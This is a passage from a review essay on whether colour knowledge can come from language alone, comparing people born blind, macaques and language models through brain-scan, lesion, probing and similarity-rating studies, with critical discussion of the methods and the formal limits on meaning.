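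The name "language-derived" is slightly too narrow, because a blind person can also work out a colour by reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore call this form "language- and cognition-derived". The scans can't show whether somebody remembers hearing about a colour or inferred it.

Monkeys can see colours but have no developed language. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) report in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* that macaques' brains also hold knowledge of object colours. The evidence came from brain scans and from tracking the monkeys' eyes, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *How Do Macaque Brains Represent Object Color Knowledge?* (2024). If Bi is right, macaques have only the form of colour knowledge that comes from seeing, while people born blind have only the form that comes from language.

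On this proposal, when a blind and a sighted participant both say that bananas are yellow, the sighted participant may be drawing on two stores of knowledge and the blind participant on only one. The same holds for the average maps of colour similarity. A close match between the groups' maps is therefore good evidence that they know the same facts, but poor evidence that the states behind their answers are the same. Philosophers dispute whether the form of knowledge that blind people lack matters to having the concept of red.

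### From location to content

Inferences from where brain activity occurs to what a person knows can be wrong in several ways. For example, a sighted person asked whether a strawberry is red may picture one after working out the answer. The visual cortex would then show colour-related activity patterns without being the source of the knowledge. Xu, Vignali and colleagues (2023), in *Similar object shape representation encoded in the inferolateral occipitotemporal cortex*, faced the same problem with touch, since a sighted person who feels an object may also picture it. They avoided it by testing early blind people, who have no visual imagery.

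Xu and colleagues found that early blind and sighted people represent the shapes of objects similarly in one area towards the back of the brain. So blind people's visual cortex can't lack colour patterns simply because nothing there works as it does in sighted people. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* calls properties like shape "remappable" because people can learn them through another sense, but colour can't be remapped.

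The same brain region can also hold different knowledge in different people. Hearing verbs like "bounce" activates a region in the left middle temporal lobe in both blind and sighted people. Some researchers conclude that the region holds the same knowledge in both groups. Others suggest that in sighted people it holds what bouncing looks like, and in blind people what it sounds like.

The experiments in *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* used verbs such as "sparkle" and "glow" to try to get around this, since only vision gives direct access to light. While in a scanner, 21 people born blind and 22 sighted people rated how similar pairs of words were in meaning. In both groups, that region responded more to event verbs than to nouns, and its patterns of activity distinguished light verbs from verbs about sounds and actions. The researchers conclude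 that concepts develop independently of sensory experience.

This conclusion is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the two-forms proposal, but the findings are compatible with it. Telling "sparkle" from "squeak" only requires knowing that one is about light and the other about sound, which anyone can learn from language. It doesn't require the fine detail on which blind and sighted people differ most, and none of the words named colours. The researchers also excluded one blind participant whose similarity judgments differed greatly from the rest of the group's. Excluding outliers is common, but it makes a group look more uniform, and variability among blind people is one of the main findings of the behavioural studies.

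A difference in location doesn't prove a difference in knowledge either. Some left-handed people process language mainly on the right side of the brain, and nobody concludes that they mean something different by their words. The difference between the two forms would be important only if they did different jobs. They might, because seeing a tomato could teach a person exactly which red it is, while language usually provides only the word "red". But that is a guess about what the forms contain, and the maps of brain activity don't show whether it is right.

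### When the connection is damaged

Brain damage can provide better evidence of what a region or connection does. Liu and colleagues studied 33 stroke patients whose colour area in the visual cortex was undamaged. They measured how intact the nerve fibres were between the visual cortex and the upper and outer parts of the left anterior temporal lobe by scanning how freely water moves along them. They also tested the patients' knowledge of object colours by asking them to match grey pictures with colour words and to judge whether objects had the right colours.

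Patients with more damage to the connection had weaker colour patterns in the visual cortex (a correlation of 0.56) and did worse on the colour tests (0.46), after controlling for the total size of the stroke. The strength of the colour patterns did not predict the test results (0.11, not statistically significant). Damage to the matching connection on the right side of the brain predicted neither the colour patterns nor the test results.

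These results support the idea that the anterior temporal lobe matters to colour knowledge in sighted as well as blind people. They are harder to reconcile with two separate stores, because if sensory-derived colour knowledge could work alone, damage to its link with the language system should have left it largely intact. This knowledge may depend on language in people, even though macaques have it without language, perhaps because people grow up hearing the names of the colours they see.

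Correlations among 33 patients can't show what caused what, and a group that size could easily be too small to reveal a modest effect of the visual cortex. Patients with a damaged connection were also worse at recognising objects and matching patches of colour. When the researchers allowed for object recognition, the connection's correlation with colour knowledge fell to 0.32 and was no longer clearly significant. So the connection may serve seeing and naming things in general.

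If sighted people do combine the two forms, people born blind differ from them by more than one missing store. Even when both give the same answer, a sighted person would know that bananas are yellow through the two systems working together, and a blind person would know it through the language system alone.

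## Colour similarity in language models trained on text

A language model trained on text can learn that orange is closer to red than to green only from writing. Researchers have tested for this knowledge by examining the numbers that models compute from colour words and by asking models to rate how similar colours are. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4 agree closely with sighted people's, but GPT-4 learned from images as well as text. In models trained on text alone, the agreement is weaker and mostly limited to the broad pattern of which colours are alike.

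### Colour words inside three early models

Later papers usually cite *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, as the source of the claim that models learn from text how colours are related. Abdou and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which were trained only on text. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to guess hidden words, and ELECTRA to spot words that a program had replaced.

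Models like these start with a word embedding for each word and then revise its numbers in a series of steps called layers, which take account of the rest of the sentence. By the last layer, "red" has different numbers in "red wine" and "red tape". The researchers compared these numbers with CIELAB as follows:

1. They put every colour word into the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt". The objects were ones that come in many colours, since a word like "banana" would favour yellow.
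2. At each layer, they averaged a model's numbers for each colour word across the sentences.
3. They placed each colour word in CIELAB using a survey in which 51 people had named 330 colour samples. The position of "red" is the average position of the samples that people called red.
4. For the 18 most common colour words, they made one table of similarities from the model's numbers and another from the CIELAB positions, and correlated the two.

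The correlation was Kendall's τ, which is based on how often two tables agree about which of two pairs of colours is more alike. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree half the time, as they would by chance. For comparison, the researchers tested simple counts of the words that appear near each colour word, and fastText, a program that learns one fixed embedding per word.

| | Best layer | Average of all layers |
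|---|---|---|
| BERT, same sentences for every colour | .24 | .19 |
| BERT, random sentences from the web | .26 | .20 |
| BERT, colour word alone | .16 | .01 |
| ELECTRA, same sentences for every colour | .23 | .16 |
| fastText | .23 | (no layers) |
| Counts of neighbouring words | .11 to .17 | (no layers) |

BERT's 0.24 is statistically significant, but BERT and CIELAB agreed on only about 62% of comparisons. Abdou and colleagues concluded that large language models capture the structure of colour "markedly better" than simple word statistics. That is true of the word counts but not of fastText, which did as well as BERT's best layer and better than its average one. BERT's best-layer result also probably overstates its performance, because it is the highest of many noisy scores.

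The models had mostly learned which broad group a colour belongs to. BERT, like CIELAB, put violet near purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but the order of colours within such groups did not consistently match. Violet, orange and purple aligned with CIELAB especially well, and warm colours aligned better than cool ones. The researchers suggest this is because the objects people talk about tend to have warm colours, while backgrounds such as sky and grass are cool.

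They also looked for features of the text that predict how well a colour word aligns. Words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", aligned less well, and words that describe many different things aligned better. How often a word appeared in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no difference. This fits van Paridon and colleagues' finding that their program learned more about colour from indirect links between words than from direct ones.

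### Predicting CIELAB coordinates

The second test in the same paper produced much higher scores. For each of the 330 colour samples, Abdou and colleagues averaged the model's lists of numbers for the names people had given that sample. If half the people called a sample green and half called it blue, its list would be midway between those for "green" and "blue". They then fitted a formula that converts these lists into CIELAB coordinates and tested it on samples they had left out. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the coordinates shuffled among the samples. The score was the share of variance the formula explained minus the share explained in the control.

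BERT scored up to 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, but fastText scored 0.72 and the word counts between 0.70 and 0.72. The scores are probably so high, and so alike, because people's naming of the samples is part of the input. Even if each colour word had a random list of numbers, the formula could still learn roughly where samples called "green" and "blue" lie, and place a new sample between them. Shuffling the coordinates doesn't rule this out, because it breaks the link between names and colours that the formula would be using. Shuffling the colour words' numbers would be a better control. The similarity tables are therefore better evidence of what the models learned from text, even though their scores are lower.

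### Asking GPT models for ratings

Newer models can answer questions, so researchers can test them much as they test people. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2024), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of colours, musical pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds. The human colour ratings used for comparison came from Gösta Ekman's 1954 study, in which people compared 14 lights of different wavelengths.

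The researchers converted each wavelength into the hex code of a screen colour. They told the model that people had described pairs of colours by their hex codes, and asked it to rate each pair's similarity from 0 to 1. The question included three real human ratings as examples, such as 0.76 for two shades of orange and 0.02 for red and sky blue. They averaged ten answers for each pair.

GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, and the older models' ratings at more than 0.6. The 2023 preprint of the paper gave 0.89 for GPT-4. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's ratings produced the colour wheel. The models did about as well on pitch and loudness, where the best correlations were 0.92 and 0.89, but much worse on consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and instrument sounds (0.42).

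GPT-4 could have computed its answers from the numbers in the hex codes, so Marjieh and colleagues tried other ways of presenting the colours.

| What GPT-4 received | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Hex codes | .84 |
| Standard web colour names | .79 |
| Pictures of the colours | .77 |
| Words that people associate with each colour | .53 |

GPT-4 did no better when shown the colours than when given their names or codes. This doesn't show that it learned about them from text, because it may have learned from images in training. The names are also an imperfect control, since every standard web colour name has a fixed hex code that GPT-4 could have recalled. The word associations are harder to convert into codes, and with them the correlation fell to 0.53, still well above chance.

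Marjieh and colleagues argue that GPT-4's advantage over the older models came from more or better text rather than images. If images were the cause, GPT-4 should have improved more on colour than on other senses. Compared with the older models' average, its correlation was higher by 0.15 on colour, 0.16 on pitch, 0.16 on taste and 0.14 on consonants. This suggests that most of the improvement was general, but it does not rule out that images helped with colour. The highest possible correlation differs between tasks, so equal gains in correlation may not reflect equal gains in knowledge.

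Ekman's ratings are also decades old and have been reprinted in other research, so they may be in the models' training data. The researchers collected new human ratings for pitch and consonants to avoid this problem, but not for colour.

### Matching colours without labels

A high correlation can hide errors about individual colours. If a model rates all reds as similar to one another and unlike all blues, its ratings will correlate well with people's even if it can't tell which reds are closest. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. They took two tables of differences between colours, removed the colours' names, and had a program work out which colour in one table corresponds to which in the other.

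Suppose that in one table red and orange differ by 2, orange and green by 5, and red and green by 6. In the other, the unnamed colours X and Y differ by 5, Y and Z by 2, and X and Z by 6. The tables match exactly only if Z is red, Y is orange and X is green. If X were matched with red, Y with orange and Z with green, the red-orange and orange-green differences would each be off by 3. The squared errors would then add up to 9 + 9 = 18, compared with 0 for the correct match.

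The program looks for the match with the smallest total error:

total error = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the difference between colours i and j in the first table, D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l in the second, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the program matches colour i with colour k. The 93 colours can be matched in far too many ways to try them all, so the researchers ran the search 500 times from different starting points and kept the best result. After that, they restored the names and counted how many colours the program had matched correctly.

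To get most colours right in this test, the two tables must share both a circular arrangement of colours and its irregularities, such as which neighbouring colours are unusually close. If the colours were evenly spaced, turning the circle by one step would fit equally well, and the program might match red with orange.

The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour-blindness, who looked at pairs of colours and rated how different they were. The GPT models received the same colours as hex codes. The researchers also calculated the distances between the colours in CIELAB and in RGB, which uses the amounts of red, green and blue light. The table compares each set of differences with the ratings from people with typical colour vision.

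| | Correlation | Colours matched correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | .62 | 11 |
| CIELAB distances | .71 | 4 |
| RGB distances | .60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour-blindness | .57 | 7 |
| Chance | 0 | 1 |

CIELAB had nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4 but almost no correct matches, so GPT-4 can't simply have been calculating CIELAB distances. GPT-3.5 made few correct matches, but more than expected by chance, and many of its errors matched a colour with a similar one. GPT-4 did slightly worse when it received pictures of the colours instead of codes.

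An attempt to match GPT-4's colour similarity ratings with those of colour-blind people paired only one colour correctly. The colour-blind people reported how the colours looked to them, while GPT-4's task was closer to predicting how people in general would rate them, and most people have typical colour vision. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 knows more about colour than colour-blind people do.

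A low matching rate is hard to interpret, because the search can miss the best match and because two tables can agree almost entirely and still fail to match. A high rate is much less likely to occur by chance. Kawakita and colleagues point out, however, that a high rate is not direct evidence of how GPT-4 represents colours internally, which outside researchers could not examine.

The CIELAB result also matters for the many other studies that use CIELAB as the standard of correctness. If people's own judgments correlate with CIELAB at only 0.71, a model that reproduced those judgments perfectly would also correlate with it at only 0.71.

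### Weak alignment in newer models

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the search inside more recent models. They tested five models trained only on text, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, and a sixth that also learned from images. The models processed thousands of colour descriptions in several languages, some practical, such as "dark green", and others invented by internet users, such as "garden's darkest night".

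At each layer, the researchers averaged a model's activations across the words of each description, then compared the similarities between these averages with the similarities between colours in CIELAB. They scored the match using centred kernel alignment, which is 0 when two sets of similarities are unrelated and 1 when they have the same pattern. The table gives scores for practical English descriptions in the four larger text-only models. The first two columns use a sample of up to 1,000 descriptions and the last two use the full set.

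| | Best layer | Last layer | Best layer, with a basic colour word | Best layer, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B) | .22 | .10 | .40 | .10 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | .21 | .07 | .36 | .09 |
| Mistral (7B) | .22 | .05 | .37 | .09 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | .19 | .02 | .31 | .07 |

(The figure in brackets is the model's size in billions of adjustable numbers.)

The alignment was weak even at its peak and had largely disappeared by the last layer. In the paper's tables the peak usually comes at layer 0 or 1, before the model has done much processing, although the abstract places it in "intermediate layers". In three of the five text-only models, the best match with CIELAB was typically in the plain word embeddings. This resembles the earlier result that fastText did as well as BERT.

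Loyola and colleagues suggest that later layers lose the structure because they prepare the model to predict the next word, which does not require knowing which colours look alike. In the layers with weak alignment, the numbers also tended to vary in fewer independent ways, so these layers may have been less able to represent fine distinctions.

A similar decline happens in some models that process images. Igali and Shamoi (2026), in *Beyond Color Geometry*, compared eleven such models with a map of human colour categories. In models trained to match images with text, agreement with the map began high and fell steadily through the layers. In models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of a picture, it stayed high to the end, presumably because filling in the gaps requires exact colours. A decline towards the last layer therefore doesn't show that a model was trained without images, since its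 task may just not require distinguishing colours.

### Colour structure shared between languages

Loyola and colleagues also compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages. If a model represents "red" and "orange" with similar numbers in English, it should do the same for their translations in French. Average agreement between languages ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across models at layer 0, and fell to between 0.29 and 0.56 by the last layer. The researchers conclude that models learn a structure that reflects how people talk about colour and is partly shared between languages, but does not closely follow how colours look.

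The first half of this conclusion needs some caution, because some languages have nearly identical colour words, such as English "violet" and German "violett", and a model may build both from some of the same word pieces. The researchers name these shared pieces as one reason for the early agreement. The contrast between language and perception is also less sharp than it sounds, because speakers of English and Korean named colours that they could see. A pattern that their languages share may therefore come partly from what they see.

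### Why the results seem to conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement between the new paper and the 2021 one is a difference in emphasis. A τ of 0.24 is not strong agreement, and the newer models agreed with CIELAB best when the descriptions were most like the common colour words that Abdou and colleagues had tested. A phrase such as "dull teal" contains no basic colour word, and a name like "garden's darkest night" is partly about gardens. Averaging the numbers for all the words in a phrase mixes everything the phrase means, so a poor match with CIELAB may be weak evidence about how the models represent colour.

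The contrast with GPT-4 has other causes too. GPT-4 is a more capable model, and it was tested on its answers, for which it could use everything it had learned. The studies of internal numbers measured how similar descriptions were overall, without asking the model anything about colour. A model may hold information that this measure misses. Loyola and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell warm colours from cool ones using Mistral's numbers at layer 6. The classifier was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the overall alignment with CIELAB at that layer was weak.

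The researchers treat this as evidence that alignment predicts how useful a layer is for colour tasks. The support is mixed, since Mistral's alignment peaked at layer 0, not layer 6, in most of the paper's tables. Of 120 correlations between alignment measures and performance on colour tasks, only 12.5% were statistically significant, and about 5% would be by chance alone. The researchers also warn that the kernel alignment scores depend on how the measure is set up and should only be used to compare layers.

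*Color Me Correctly* (Tsai, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) compared similarities between eleven basic colour words, as represented in the part of an image generator that processes text, with similarities in CIELAB. The two matched much better within the groups of warm, neutral and cool colours than across all eleven words. In BERT, the broad groups matched but the order within them often didn't. However, each group in *Color Me Correctly* contains only a few words, so a high correlation within one can easily arise by chance. The part of the image generator that processes text may also have learned from images as well as text.

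### What counts as learning from text alone

"Text-only" can describe either what a model receives in a test or what it was trained on. GPT-4 usually received only text in these experiments. Marjieh and colleagues describe it as trained on images too, but Hauptman and colleagues took their version to be trained only on text. Many of today's leading models are trained on both.

Comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 doesn't show what GPT-4 learned from images, because the two also differ in amount of training and in other ways. In experiments they called preliminary, Abdou and colleagues tested two early models trained on both text and images and found no major differences from the text-only models.

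Colour codes are a different problem, because they are text. The hex code #FF0000 means 255 units of red light and none of green or blue. Orange is #FFA500 (255, 165, 0) and blue is #0000FF (0, 0, 255). Treating these numbers as coordinates puts red 165 units from orange and about 361 from blue. A model can therefore use arithmetic to work out that orange is closer to red than blue is, without knowing anything else about colour. RGB distances alone correlate with people's ratings at 0.60, so GPT-3.5's correlation of 0.62 is almost no better than arithmetic would achieve.

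Text also describes the colour wheel in words and contains colour coordinates other than hex codes. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 still produced a colour wheel when given coordinates in CIELAB or the related system CIELUV instead of hex codes.

Colour codes and colour science in the training text are a confound when testing what a person could pick up from conversation and novels, but not when measuring how much information about colour exists in writing. The ratings in the GPT studies mainly address how much information exists in writing. The tests of BERT and fastText come closer to showing what a person could pick up, since they used ordinary colour words in sentences, though the models' training text came partly from the web and so may have included some codes.

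### What text-only models have shown

Among models trained only on text, BERT, ELECTRA and fastText still show weak alignment, and the early layers of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen show similar alignment. These models also separate warm from cool colours well. This separation is closer to the two clusters that Shepard and Cooper found among blind participants than to the circle that Marmor found, although the methods are too different for a direct comparison.

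The correlations above 0.6 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also hold up, but they are weaker evidence because simple arithmetic on the colour codes does well too. GPT-3.5's 11 matches in 93 are better evidence, because RGB distances produced only 5. GPT-4's 85 matches and its correlation of 0.84 are not evidence about models trained only on text, because GPT-4 also learned from images.

Other research gives some reason to expect text-only models to have weaker sensory knowledge. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) describes a study in which such models' ratings of words matched people's best on qualities that have little to do with the senses or movement. Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen-3 models is the nearest thing to a controlled test for colour, and the model that took images did better.

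The text-only models in these studies are either several years old or small, and larger versions of BERT aligned with CIELAB better than smaller ones. The text-only models may have missed the finer structure because text doesn't contain it or because they were not capable enough to learn it. A large model trained only on text without colour codes could help show which, especially if researchers tested it on the names of the same 93 colours.

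## What text leaves open about which colour a word names

A learner can know from a list of similarities that "red" is close to "orange" and far from "green" without knowing which of the colours people see is red. Marmor expected her early-blind students to have this problem, so she doubted they could point to the red things in a room if they suddenly gained sight. How much a learner is missing depends on how evenly colours are spaced and on whether anyone gives her a few examples.

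### Relabelling a circle of nine colours

Suppose nine colour names are equally spaced around a circle, in the order red, orange, gold, yellow, green, turquoise, blue, violet and purple. A woman born blind knows the distance between every pair of names. She gains sight, and a friend hands her nine unlabelled paint chips in these colours. She can see which chips look alike, so she lays them out in a circle, and then she has to write a name on each.

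There are 362,880 ways to put nine names on nine chips, and her knowledge rules out nearly all of them. "Red" could go on any of the nine chips, and the other names could then run clockwise or anticlockwise. That leaves 9 × 2 = 18 labellings that keep every distance the same, only one of which is correct.

If the friend points out the red chip, two labellings remain: the right one and its mirror image, which swaps orange with purple, gold with violet, yellow with blue, and green with turquoise. A woman who chose the mirror image would call a lemon blue. If the friend points out any second colour, only the right labelling is left. (Any second colour will do because nine is an odd number. On a circle of ten colours, the one directly opposite red keeps its place in the mirror image, so pointing it out wouldn't help.)

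### Why real colours leave fewer choices

Real colours are not evenly spaced, and they differ in lightness and strength as well as hue. The full yellow of a computer screen is about 97 CIELAB units from white, while full blue is about 150. Someone who swapped yellow with blue would get their distances from white wrong. Swapping white with black as well wouldn't fix this, because yellow and blue are almost equally far from black (137 and 138 units).

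If every way of reassigning the colour names would change at least one distance between colours, a learner who knows the distances exactly can identify every colour without any examples. Kawakita and colleagues relied on such irregularities in the distances to match colour structures without labels. But if the distances are known only roughly, as with the text-only models in the studies so far, several labellings may fit about equally well.

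### Teaching GPT-3 some of the colours

*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) reports the first direct test of whether a text-only model can work out the names of other colours from examples. The test used GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models. Each prompt listed 63 RGB codes with their names, such as (255, 0, 0) with "red". Six were the primary and secondary colours, and the other 57 came from one region of colour space, such as the shades of red. The prompt ended with the code of a colour outside that region, such as a shade of blue, and the model had to name it. The 367 colour names and codes used in the test came from the dataset in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*.

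Many web pages list colour codes with their names, so a model could have memorised the answers. To test this, the researchers rotated the whole set of colours around an axis in RGB space by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. This gave every name a new code but kept the distances between colours the same, as in the 18 relabellings of the circle. They also shuffled the names among the codes at random, which destroyed the pattern of distances. A model that relied on memory should do badly on the rotated codes, while one that relied on how colours are related should do about as well on them as on the real codes, and badly only on the random ones.

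| | GPT-3, first answer right | GPT-3, one of three answers right | Largest GPT-2, first answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real codes | 23% | 34% | 10% |
| Rotated codes | 21% | 36% | 9% |
| Random codes | 11% | 13% | 6% |

(The paper's text gives GPT-3 a score of over 40% on colours, but its table gives 23%.)

GPT-3's scores fit the second prediction. A name picked at random from the 367 would almost never be right. GPT-3's answers, right and wrong together, were on average 96 RGB units from the correct colour, compared with 175 for a random colour name. The researchers take this as a sign that its mistakes were often reasonable.

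The scoring was generous, though, counting "red" as right when the correct name was "deep tuscan red". A model could therefore do fairly well by copying the name of the nearest code in the prompt, because "blue" would count as right for "navy blue". This requires knowing which numbers are close, but nothing about colour. Copying would work equally well with real and rotated codes and badly with random ones, which is the pattern the researchers found. They compared the models only with random guessing, not with a copying rule. However, they report that a stricter scoring rule gave lower scores but the same trends. Copying can't explain the trends under that rule, because the prompt did not contain the names the model had to produce.

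Some later papers draw stronger conclusions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the best explanation for GPT-3's success with rotated codes is that it had learned the structure of colour space. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) takes the result to suggest that language models may represent colour words in nearly the same arrangement as RGB, though it describes the task backwards, as if the model were given names and produced codes. GPT-3 probably knew something about how colours are related, but the main scores can't show how much.

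In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) collected almost a million colour descriptions and fitted a mapping from language models' internal representations of them to a colour space. The two aligned for practical one-word names, but much less closely for subjective or abstract descriptions.

*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) used a board game in which players guess which square on a large colour grid a word refers to. The models put "banana" on yellow and "pig" on pink, as people did, but they put "apple", "toad" and "axolotl" (a pink salamander) all on the same blue square. English training text often describes apples as red, so the models probably failed to connect the word with a place on the grid.

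### A formal limit on what words convey

People also use colour words loosely. "Blue" can mean navy or sky blue, and a listener may need to see what the speaker is looking at to know which. In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) set out to prove how much of a speaker's meaning a system must miss if it receives only the words.

In their model, a speaker intends a meaning M in a context C and produces an utterance U. The context is everything except the utterance, such as the objects in view and the earlier conversation, and the listener shares it. Uncertainty about the meaning, measured in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss), then has two parts:

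H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the listener's uncertainty after hearing the words. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the listener also knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume this term is small, because people usually understand each other. The last term is the uncertainty that only the context can remove.

For a finite number of possible meanings, a standard result called Fano's inequality limits p, the probability of recovering the meaning from the words alone:

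p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(|M| − 1)

Here |M| is the number of possible meanings and H₂(p) is the uncertainty about an event with probability p. If there are four possible shades and the word leaves all of them equally likely, H(M | U) is 2 bits and the limit is 25%, the same as guessing. The limit can also be much higher than the best possible score. If the word narrows the four shades to two equally likely ones, H(M | U) is 1 bit and the limit is about 81%, but the best possible score is 50%.

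The theorem applies to any system that receives only the utterance, however much text it has learned from, and equally to a sighted person who reads the message in another room. It limits how well either can recover what a particular speaker meant, which is different from knowing what "blue" means in English.

The colour test used data from a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One describes a chip, for example as "darkish red", and the other clicks on the chip they think is meant. Cheng and Cotterell kept 38,975 successful rounds and gave the descriptions, without the chips, to six models. Three had learned only from text and three also from images. A small network then learned to convert each model's internal numbers into the CIELAB coordinates of the described chip, scaled from 0 to 1. A second theorem, for continuous meanings such as colours, set an upper limit of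 70% on the share of guesses within 0.2 of the right colour. All six models stayed below that limit, including the three trained on images, which also couldn't see the three chips the speaker was choosing from.

The proof of this second theorem seems to have a gap. It divides colour space into cells around fixed points at least 0.4 apart, and assumes that a guess within 0.2 of the right colour is always in the same cell. This can fail near a border. Along a line with fixed points at 0 and 0.4, a colour at 0.19 is in the first cell and a guess of 0.21 is in the second, though they are only 0.02 apart. The argument would work if every true colour were on a fixed point, but real colours aren't. The 70% figure also depends on how well a trained classifier predicted the cell from the description, so a better classifier might have raised it. The first theorem does not have these problems.

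The experiment also doesn't test the relabelling problem, because the small network learned from about 31,000 descriptions paired with their true colours. The experiment shows how much detail colour words leave out even after a system has learned which colours they name.

### Sensory ratings and training on images

Colour may be one case of a wider weakness. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared four models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from thousands of people. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Others were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or about movement, such as how much they experience it through actions of the hand. For each quality, the researchers tested whether a model's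 ratings matched a person's as closely as two people's ratings matched each other.

| Model | Training | General qualities matched, out of 7 | Senses matched, out of 6 | Types of movement matched, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 showed the largest gains over GPT-3.5 on the qualities most closely related to vision, and Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that images helped. Marjieh and colleagues compared the same two models and found evidence against this. Neither comparison isolates the effect of images.

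The ratings give little information about colour itself. The visual question asks how strongly people experience a thing by sight, so a model could match people's rating for "carrot" exactly and still label carrots purple. Speed and colleagues' early-blind participants gave nearly the same average rating for vision as sighted people. The text-only models' poor match with people's sensory ratings may therefore be due as much to how these models learn as to what language contains.

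Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a better-controlled comparison between text-only models and versions of the same models that developers had also trained on images. One test checked whether a model's numbers for a word, such as "black", were closer to those for a word of similar meaning ("sable") than to those for a contrasting word ("white"). Guessing would score 50%.

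| Text-only model and its image-trained version | All sensory words | Visual words |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and VisualBERT | 72% and 64% | 70% and 66% |
| Vicuna and LLaVA-Vicuna | 58% and 58% | 59% and 60% |
| Mistral and LLaVA-Mistral | 67% and 67% | 64% and 65% |
| Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL | 63% and 63% | 59% and 59% |

Training on images made almost no difference, except that VisualBERT did worse than BERT. CLIP, which learned by matching images with text, had the best score on visual words, 75%, but the comparison included no text-only version of it. Most models put "green" closer to "red" than to "verdant". This is a natural mistake for a system that learns from context, because almost any sentence about green socks would also make sense about red ones.

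The second test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions on topics such as how the hue of burgundy differs from red. The image-trained version did better in all four pairs of models, but by only 2.3 percentage points on average. The best model overall scored 69%, compared with 86% for people.

These results cast doubt on whether images greatly improve models' answers about the senses. But both tests used only words, so they can't show whether images teach a model which colour is red. A model that had learned to pick out red things in photographs could get the same score as one that had never been given an image.

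### Whether a few examples are enough

Two examples settle the names of all nine colours on an evenly spaced circle, and GPT-3 did better than chance with 63. Text might therefore provide nearly everything, with a few examples supplying the rest, but an RGB code is also text. When GPT-3 connects "red" with (255, 0, 0), it connects one string of characters with another. A text-only model has only words and numbers, with no colours to match them to, as the woman with the paint chips had. It can't use the uneven spacing of real colours either, since that helps only someone who can compare the words with the colours. Patel and Pavlick say their method is limited to things that text can represent.

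But RGB codes differ from most text because machines convert them to and from light. A text-only model can write the code for a web page that appears red on a screen. A camera converts light into codes, so a program that passed those codes to the model could let it name the colour of a shirt. Talking colour detectors already do something similar for blind people. The model may therefore mainly lack a sensor and enough examples to interpret its readings. The examples would have to cover different lighting, since a white shirt under a red bulb gives the camera a reddish code.

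In practice, researchers have used far more than two examples. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's sensory and movement ratings of more than 2,000 English words. These ratings, like colour codes, are text. On words outside that training, the correlation between the model's similarity structure and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58, but training on questions and answers about the senses helped much less. The gains carried over well to new words and another language, but less well to a different kind of task.

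*Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, 2022) used pictures as its examples. The experiment left a text-only language model unchanged and trained only a simple linear conversion from an image model's internal numbers to input for the language model. The language model then performed competitively on tasks such as captioning pictures. If the two models had organised the world very differently, such a simple conversion should not have worked. This is better evidence than the RGB test that text teaches a structure that fits what people see. However, the conversion had to learn from a large collection of captioned pictures, and people had already written in the captions which things are red.

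## Whether one can have the concept of red without seeing colour

Suppose a woman called Ruth was born blind. She correctly says that red is closer to orange than to green, but she doesn't know that strawberries are red. Like her, many blind adults in the experiments knew something about how colours are related but didn't always know which things have which colours. Philosophers disagree about whether someone like Ruth has the concept of red or only the word.

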